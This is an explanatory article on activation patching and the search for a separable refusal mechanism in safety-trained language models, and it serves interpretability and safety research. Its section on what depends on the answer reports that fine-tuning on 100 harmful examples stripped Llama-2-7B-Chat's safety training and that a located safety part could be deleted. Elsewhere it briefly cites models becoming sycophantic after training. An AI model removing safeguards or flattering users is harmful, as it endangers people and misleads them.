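# Activation Patching and the Search for Separable Safety-Trained Parts of Language Models

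## What safety training changes, and what a separable part would be

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a neural network into another and measuring how the output changes. If the swap changes the behaviour, that value and the part of the network that computed it were involved in producing the behaviour.

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse requests for help with harmful activities such as making weapons or committing fraud. Researchers use activation patching and several related methods to find out whether a safety-trained model contains a distinct part responsible for this behaviour, one they could remove or transfer to another model without disturbing the rest.

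### How developers make a chat model

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If the document so far is a question, the most likely continuation may be an answer or another question.

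Post-training turns the base model into one people can talk to. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which keeps the next-token objective but applies it to prompts paired with good responses. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score responses as human raters would, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a scoring model. Many recent pipelines end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), replaces the learned scorer with a fixed rule. For example, a program can check a mathematical answer.

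The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models, which gives an idea of the stages' relative sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a "midtraining" stage added 100 billion tokens of selected material. Training the base model with 32 billion weights took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts for the 7-billion-weight reasoning model, or 4%, concerned safety. That model scored 65.8 on the team's safety tests after SFT, 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning ran for longer in the larger model and raised its score more, from 68.8 to 83.6.

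Safety behaviour in these models therefore built up over several training stages, but other traits can emerge mostly in one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through reinforcement learning.

A fine-tuned model is one that developers have trained further from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. It counts as safety-trained only if the further training taught it to refuse or avoid harm, and a model labeled "Instruct" may not meet this condition. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in one benchmark.

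### The same request before and after safety training

The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its reply with "I cannot fulfill your request" when asked for detailed instructions on breaking into someone's house. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave this model and its base model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. The base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the chat model to none. For Google's Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% before tuning and 2.1% after. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

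Base models refuse some harmful requests, though for a while many researchers assumed they did not. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, compared three base models with their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models 90%, while both refused only 3% of harmless ones. Newer base models can be quite selective. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that the Olmo-3-7B base model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In eight attempts at each, it always refused to explain how to commit a massacre and never refused to explain how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Still, 27.3% of its responses to the unsafe prompts were harmful.

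Recent base models refuse partly because they have been trained on more than ordinary web text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into Olmo 3's midtraining, and web pages collected after late 2022 contain transcripts of ChatGPT refusing requests. But this cannot be the whole explanation. *Base LLMs refuse too* also reports that LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, refused about half of the harmful requests, often by claiming that it didn't understand or wasn't able to comply. Refusal is common enough in human writing that a model trained to predict text will sometimes produce it.

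Changing the pretraining data can shift a base model's behaviour further. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that such changes raised base models' scores on alignment tests, and that the benefit carried over after post-training. Comparing a base model with its safety-trained successor therefore measures what the later training added to a model that may already have had much of the behaviour.

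### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B has 32. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $l$ is

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l,$$

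where $a_l$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_l$ that of its multilayer perceptron, or MLP. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector into a score for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution or substitute another and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For each token, a head computes a query, a key, and a value. The value holds the information the head can carry to other positions. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value the head adds to the current position. A single layer may have dozens of heads, each with its own pattern of matching.

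The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number from the residual stream, then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by that number. A neuron that responds strongly to mentions of explosives, for example, would push the stream in the same direction every time it fires.

When a model generates a reply, the software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and reuses them to avoid processing the whole prompt again for every new token. The computation for a new token gets all its information about the prompt from this store, so replacing the stored keys and values alters the model's record of the prompt without changing any weights.

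Activations are the internal numbers a network computes for each input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same number of layers and the same vector width, so an activation from one can be inserted at the corresponding place in the other.

### Three hypotheses about what training did

Safety training changes a model's behaviour by changing its weights, but that alone doesn't explain how the new weights produce the new behaviour. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, contrast two possibilities. Training may build new mechanisms that displace the earlier computation, or it may mostly move the model's internal representations into regions that mechanisms in the base model already treat differently.

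On the added-part hypothesis, the safety-trained model contains something with no counterpart in the base model, such as a new detector of harmful requests that triggers a refusal. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) write in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that people often picture chat training as a mask on top of the base model's raw capabilities. This picture fits the hypothesis because a mask can be removed in one piece, leaving what is underneath unchanged.

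The adjusted-machinery hypothesis starts from the fact that base models already refuse some requests. If a base model can distinguish a request about killing people from one about killing a Python process, and can write an apology, then safety training may only have had to strengthen the connection between recognizing a harmful request and apologizing. A researcher would then expect to find the same components at work in the base model and the safety-trained model, but more active in the safety-trained one.

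Training may instead have made small changes nearly everywhere, with refusal depending on their combined effect. In that case, no group of components much smaller than the whole model would carry the behaviour. Dumas and colleagues report an informal experiment that partly supports this. They replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the chat version's layers, a few at a time, and the model's behaviour shifted smoothly from base to chat. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt manner. Its answer to who had trained it changed less gradually. The hybrid named OpenAI until the replacement reached layers 20 to 25, then named Google. Behaviours in the same model may well differ in how separable they are.

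The diffuse-change and adjusted-machinery hypotheses can also both be true. Training could strengthen an existing mechanism through thousands of tiny changes. It might then be easy to find the mechanism but very hard to isolate what training contributed to it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known position in this debate is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment training teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the examples showed how to refuse a bad request, yet the model responded safely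 to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Of the ten prompts with malicious intent, it responded safely to only six. A smaller LLaMA of the same generation already refused about half of harmful requests without fine-tuning, so it is hard to say how much of the 80% was due to the 13 examples.

If post-training mainly selects among things the model can already do, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, then safety training has little need to add a new part and is more likely to adjust existing machinery. But the hypothesis has not held up well as a claim about capabilities in general. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models on growing sets of examples and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".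 *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) found a similar division in a small Olmo model, where SFT supplied the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning.

Alignment's gains in safety look more superficial than its gains in mathematics. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze every layer of the base Llama-2 models and trained only the output layer to imitate the chat versions. In the 7-billion-weight model, this cut the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 66% to zero, the same as the chat model's. Across two model sizes, the same method recovered only 58% of the gain in mathematics. The frozen layers of the base model must therefore already have carried enough information to tell when to refuse. The experiment does not show whether the chat model itself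 refuses by means of its output layer.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) states the hypothesis more precisely. It defines the complexity $C(T_\delta)$ of a task $T$ as the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of $\delta$ on it, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ as the length of the shortest such program that can also use a model with weights $\theta$. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that for many useful tasks $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small. In the paper's experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes adapted a pretrained model to perform strongly on some tasks.

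However, a change that takes little information to describe may still be spread across the network. For example, such a short program could contain a few compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them, which may alter every weight. Evidence that safety training adds little information is therefore evidence against a large new mechanism, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone could remove the change.

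### Four tests for a separable part

Someone who calls a set of heads, neurons or weights "the refusal part" is making several claims at once, and an experiment usually tests only one of them. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, suppose a base model refuses 10 of 100 harmful requests and its safety-trained successor refuses 95. Researchers compare the two models and pick out twenty neurons in a middle layer.

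The first test is whether the twenty neurons are necessary, meaning that removing them from a model that has the behaviour removes the behaviour. They pass, because setting them to zero in the safety-trained model reduces refusals from 95 to 12.

Conversely, a part is sufficient if inserting it into a model that lacks the behaviour produces that behaviour. The researchers copy the neurons' values from the safety-trained model into the base model as both process the same requests. Refusals rise only from 10 to 14, so the part is not sufficient. Perhaps the neurons send a signal that later layers in the safety-trained model convert into a refusal, but that the base model's later layers don't use.

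The researchers then find that zeroing the neurons also lowered the model's score on a reading test from 80 to 45. Selectivity requires that changing the part affect refusal and leave other behaviours alone, so these neurons do not meet that requirement. A damaged model may stop refusing simply because it no longer does most things properly.

The last requirement is stability, which means that other data, random seeds and methods must lead to the same part. The researchers repeat their search with a new set of harmful requests and get another list of twenty neurons, only six of which were on the original list. They can fairly claim that refusal in this model passes through the neurons they first found, but they have not found a module.

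The gap between necessity and sufficiency also appears in real models. Sharma and Trivedi give two possible explanations for why a fine-tuned model loses a behaviour when base-model activations are inserted at some layer. The trained change may lie in the layers before that point, or the later layers may be unable to overcome the inserted activations. Telling these apart requires the opposite swap, from the fine-tuned model into the base model. For some behaviours, the researchers needed many more fine-tuned layers to install the behaviour than to remove it. Studies that look for a "safety region" among the weights have published their own criteria.

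### What depends on the answer

Dumas and colleagues argue that the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to understand than the whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes. They also note that many worrying behaviours emerge during fine-tuning, and ask whether comparing a model's internals before and after it could have stopped OpenAI from releasing an extremely sycophantic update. If training leaves a separable part, an inspector could examine that part before release, but if the change is diffuse, the inspector has to rely on behavioural tests and will miss any behaviour they don't trigger.

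A developer who knew where a separable part was could also protect it, by freezing or monitoring it while customers fine-tuned the rest of the model. An attacker with access to the weights could use the same knowledge to delete it. Attackers can already undo much of a model's safety training without that knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six update steps the rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

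*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models can refuse less after fine-tuning on harmless data even though a linear classifier can still tell from their activations whether a request is harmful. The information needed for refusing can therefore remain after refusals decline. This is evidence against the idea that safety behaviour sits in one place and disappears as a unit, which such a quick collapse might suggest.

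## How activation patching finds the parts behind a behaviour

A linear classifier may be able to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations, even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes its reply. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Activation patching is a controlled way to do this because the replacement value comes from another run of the same model.

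### One patch, step by step

A researcher starts with two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different next tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". Suppose the researcher wants to know which parts of the model get from the landmark to the city. The Colosseum prompt can serve as the clean prompt and the Louvre prompt as the corrupted one, which here means only that it leads to a different answer. The procedure then takes three runs:

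1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value stored from the clean run. All later layers compute as usual.

The clean run supplies the activation and the corrupted run receives it. If the prediction in the third run moves towards "Rome", the head's output carried information about the landmark. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, usually starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token position, then moving to single heads or neurons. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

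The usual readout is a difference between two logits, which are the output layer's scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Here it would be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Writing $LD$ for this difference, the recovery score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and +1.4 in the patched run. The score is then (1.4 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.6, so patching this one activation restored 60% of the difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a negative score means it pushed the model further from the clean answer.

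The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping activations between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation would locate where the model represents the language of the text. The model might also depend heavily on a component that represents that the answer should be a place, but this component would have much the same value on the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, so swapping it between them would change little.

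### From drug trials to language models

The idea of activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a language model's neurons and attention heads as intermediate variables, like the aspirin in this example.

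Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mostly in OpenAI's GPT-2 models. In their worked example, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man", which is an activation patch. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In a related experiment on attention, intervening on only 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as intervening on all of them.

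In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version called causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They added random noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens (such as "Space Needle") as they enter the first layer, instead of writing a second prompt. They then restored one clean activation at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the effect of the MLPs peaked at 6.6 points and that of the attention heads at 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

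### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Causal tracing inserts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour. This is called denoising. Researchers can also insert corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, to test whether the behaviour depends on that activation. The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

Consider a toy network with two heads, A and B, that feed a single output neuron. Each head is on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one. In one version of the network, either head suffices: the logit difference is +3 if at least one head is on and −1 otherwise. In the other version the network needs both heads, so the difference is +3 only if both are on. A researcher who patches head A alone gets these results:

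| Network | Clean value of A put into the corrupted run | Corrupted value of A put into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | −1 rises to +3 | stays at +3 |
| Both heads necessary | stays at −1 | +3 falls to −1 |

Patching head B gives the same results. Noising misses both heads when either one suffices, because switching off one leaves the other to produce the behaviour. If the behaviour requires both heads, denoising misses them, because restoring one leaves the other off. Patching A and B together would reveal them in either network, but a model with hundreds of heads has too many combinations to try. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows more generally that patching one site at a time often cannot test how two sites interact.

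Denoising can also make one component seem solely responsible for a behaviour that depends on several. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. Restoring the neuron's clean value is sufficient to bring back "Prize", because that value already reflects the head's output, but the neuron could not have reached that value without the head.

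This kind of sufficiency is also weaker than a separable safety part would require, because the restored activation comes from the same model it is patched into, and that model's later layers can already use it.

### Following paths through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result of these methods, a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of cases, and the average difference was 3.56.

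An ordinary patch to a head affects everything after it, so the researcher cannot tell whether the head acted on the output directly or by way of another head. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes only what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. The method works as follows:

1. Store the activations from the original sentence and from a version with three unrelated names.
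2. Run the original sentence again with the sender set to its value from the new version and all other heads held at their original values. Record what the receiver would now take in.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let everything after it compute normally.

The change in the logit difference then measures how much that one path matters.

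Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first finding three "name mover" heads that act on it directly. At the last position of the sentence, these heads gave an average of 59% of their attention to the indirect object, and their output raised the logit of the name they attended to. To check that the heads copy names in general, they passed the representations of names straight through each head's weights. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

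To find out why the name movers favour "Mary", Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the name movers' queries. They found four earlier heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, "John", and called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for subject. These heads depend on others that detect the repetition. The whole circuit finds the names, suppresses the repeated one and outputs the other.

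Patching also helped show what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with values from sentences in which either the identity or the position of the repeated name had changed. Changing the identity lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while changing the position lowered it to −0.99, so position matters more. The account also led the researchers to expect that repeating both names would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time.

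The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It makes up 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at each token position. But it covers only attention heads, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Choosing the replacement and the readout

To switch off a component, a researcher has to replace its output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but it isn't neutral, because later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they used each head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. An average removes whatever varies between those sentences, such as which name comes where, and keeps what they share, such as their grammar. A counterfactual replacement, taken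 from a single matched prompt, also has the advantage of being a value the model actually produces on an ordinary input.

The random noise of causal tracing has no such guarantee. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the factual recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with counterfactual prompts, and the clear peak in the middle layers largely disappeared. Depending on the settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with counterfactual prompts. Noise may disrupt the mechanism as well as removing information, as it seems to have done in the indirect-object circuit. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. After Zhang and Nanda added noise to the repeated name, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the first mention of the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered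 only about half of the logit difference, whereas with counterfactual sentences it recovered all of it.

Even with counterfactual prompts, the results depend on which words change. When Zhang and Nanda replaced only the second "John" and patched heads one at a time, they detected just one of the three name movers. When they instead changed both names in the first clause, they found all three with nearly every variant of the method.

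The choice of readout can matter as much. If the readout is probability, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two "negative name mover" heads that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of them using probability, because the correct name's probability in their corrupted runs was already only 0.03 and no patch could lower it by more than that. They detected both heads using logit difference.

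Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer logit difference, but they warn that it can give credit to patches that merely damage the model. In the Colosseum example, a patch that destroyed the model's information about both cities might make the two logits equal. The difference would rise from −1 to 0, for a recovery score of 0.25, even though the patch had restored nothing about Rome. They advise checking the two logits separately and computing several readouts. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) note in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the choice of readout can change which components rank as the most important.

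### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated much of it with an algorithm called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream.

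ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the value with the one from a corrupted prompt, then measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the full model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves it out permanently. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

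Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on several circuits that researchers had already found by hand. One of them completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. For this circuit, ACDC kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and the earlier researchers had identified all 68. ACDC was less reliable on other circuits. The results depended heavily on the threshold, the readout and the corrupted prompts, and ACDC tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

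It is also slow, since every edge requires its own run of the model. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effect of each patch instead of carrying it out. For an activation with value $e_{\text{clean}}$ in the clean run and $e_{\text{corr}}$ in the corrupted run, the estimated change in a readout $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

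The last term is the gradient, the rate at which the readout changes as the activation moves slightly away from its clean value. If a neuron's value goes from 2 to 5 and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated change in the readout is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. This method saves runs because a single backward pass, the procedure developers use to compute gradients in training, gives the gradients for all activations at once. For one pair of prompts, two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score all 32,000 edges, while testing them one by one would take about 32,000 runs.

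Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge in this way and kept those with the largest estimated effects. On two of three tasks, their method matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did. It can't use KL divergence as its readout, because the divergence is at its minimum before the researcher changes anything, so its gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the estimates can also be badly wrong, mainly because later layers respond nonlinearly. Syed and colleagues suggest using attribution patching to narrow down the edges, then running ACDC on those that remain.

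### How good is a circuit?

Researchers judge a circuit first by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate or patch everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the negative name movers or the "backup" name movers, which take over when a researcher removes the regular ones. This circuit came even closer to the full model's score, which shows that a circuit can be highly faithful and still leave out heads that the model can use for the task.

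They proposed two further criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference after the researcher has replaced all the missing components with their averages. A circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. In other words, removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. The toy network in which either head suffices shows why this matters. A circuit containing only head A is perfectly faithful, but removing A destroys the circuit and leaves the model unharmed. A circuit is minimal if every component matters in at least some setting, so that for each component there is some set $K$ whose removal makes that component's contribution visible.

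The indirect-object circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. It did well on the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original score. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

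These three criteria cover only part of what a separable safety mechanism would need. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient within its own model, and completeness includes a test of necessity, because $K$ can be the whole circuit. But none of the three tests selectivity, because they all measure performance on a single task. A circuit could pass them all even if removing it ruined the model's grammar.

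Researchers need to repeat a circuit search to check whether its results are stable. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five small models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Two different lists of edges may therefore describe the same mechanism. The paper also reports that many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the selected edges, which raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

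Circuits do not always carry over so well when the wording changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports on indirect-object circuits that attribution patching found in GPT-2, each limited to 5% of the edges. Across several variants of the task, such as passive sentences or a third person, the circuits' faithfulness never exceeded 0.42 and was often negative.

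### Why refusal is harder to patch

Researchers return to the indirect-object task partly because it suits activation patching. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two of the reasons, a right answer that is a single token and sentences that vary in controlled ways, but refusal has neither advantage.

Matched prompts are hard to write. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" share most of their wording but differ in topic as well as in harmfulness, so patching from one to the other will pick out components that distinguish violence from computing, along with any that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Averaging over many pairs on different topics helps only if the harmful and harmless requests do not differ consistently in some other way. The two prompts in a pair may also have different numbers of tokens.

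It is also unclear which logits to compare. Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals usually start with "I", but a helpful answer can too, and other models word their refusals differently. A researcher could score a whole phrase instead. For continuations of several words, Vig and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a phrase of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.08 would score $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.08} = 0.2$. This score changes smoothly, but it covers only the phrase the researcher chose. A patch might make "I cannot" less likely by making "I'm sorry" more likely.

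The alternative is to let the model finish its reply and have a person or another model judge whether it refused. This catches refusals in any wording, but it usually reduces the result to yes or no. If ten heads each contribute a little to a refusal, removing any one of them may not change the judgement, which would make all ten look irrelevant. Attribution patching also no longer works directly, because a judgement of generated text has no gradient. The researcher must also decide whether to apply the patch once or at every new token, since each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

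Conmy and colleagues recommend studying a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one will yield a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. Refusal may well be such a mixture. The model has to recognize that a request is harmful, favour declining over answering, and word the refusal, and different components may handle each step. A search that measures only the first few tokens could return a faithful circuit for writing "I cannot" and miss the components that recognize harm.

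## What a patching result can and cannot prove

A patching experiment measures how a model's output changes when one activation is artificially replaced with one from a different run. Researchers usually want to conclude something broader, for example that a head would have the same effect if other heads changed too, or that the model does a certain job in one place. These conclusions rest on assumptions that can fail. When they do, a component can look important even though the model doesn't use it, or a component that matters can be missed. Either error could mislead someone looking for a separable refusal mechanism.

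### Interactions that single patches miss

Suppose component A feeds into component B, and the numbers $a$ and $b$ describe their outputs. B normally copies A, so $b = a$, and both equal 1 on the clean prompt. One researcher thinks the model's readout is $b$, and another thinks it is $b + (a-1)(b-a)$.

Researchers can't distinguish the two formulas by patching one component at a time. If they patch A, B recomputes and copies the new value, so $b - a = 0$ and the extra term disappears. If they patch only B, A keeps its clean value, so $a - 1 = 0$ and the term also disappears. They have to set both at once, for example to $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, where the first formula gives 1 and the second gives 0. The formulas describe quite different mechanisms, since in the second, the result is 0 whenever $a = 0$, so B has no effect there.

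Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single patches can miss when each component depends linearly on the earlier ones. They allowed the readout to be any polynomial of degree three or less. With two components, such a polynomial has ten coefficients, but single patches can determine only seven independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% of the dimensions undetermined. With five components, they determine 16 out of 56 and leave 71.4% undetermined. The problem is milder for some other kinds of connection. If one component affects another through a softmax, the function that attention heads use to turn matching scores into weights, no polynomial term can go completely undetected by single patches.

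Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching a single layer always gave some evidence of every polynomial of degree three or less, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the interaction that the researchers predicted from the connection between the layers produced a mean-square signal more than ten times as large when they patched both layers together as when they patched only one.

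The remedy is to run the missing combinations. Let $Y$ be the readout, $a$ and $b$ the clean outputs, and $a'$ and $b'$ their replacements. Kadu and colleagues compute

$$T = Y(a', b') - Y(a', b) - Y(a, b') + Y(a, b).$$

The first two terms give B's effect after A has changed, and the last two subtract B's effect while A is clean. If $T$ is zero, B's effect is the same in both cases. In the example above, with both replacements equal to 0, $T$ is 0 under the first formula and 1 under the second.

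The researchers tried this on the indirect-object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, the root mean square of $T$ was only 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, so the single-patch measurement was nearly right. The error could be larger for individual states, and the largest value of $T$ in a run was typically 17.4% of that effect. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small values, although the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. Because the researchers forced the name mover's output, the test shows only that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively. It leaves out the S-inhibition heads' main role in the circuit, which is to change where the name movers attend.

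### Backup heads and self-repair

Interactions also explain why inserting clean values and inserting corrupted ones can give such different answers. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction},$$

where the interaction measures how far a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. One name mover in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, has a very large interaction. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The interaction was therefore −2.281. A researcher who only broke components would conclude that this head hardly matters.

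One cause of such gaps is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023), who called this the Hydra effect after observing that backup heads contributed more when important heads were missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured self-repair for individual heads. Ablating head 2 in layer 10 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once they had also ablated the name movers. Head 2 in layer 11 normally reduces performance on the task, but it improved performance when the name movers were ablated.

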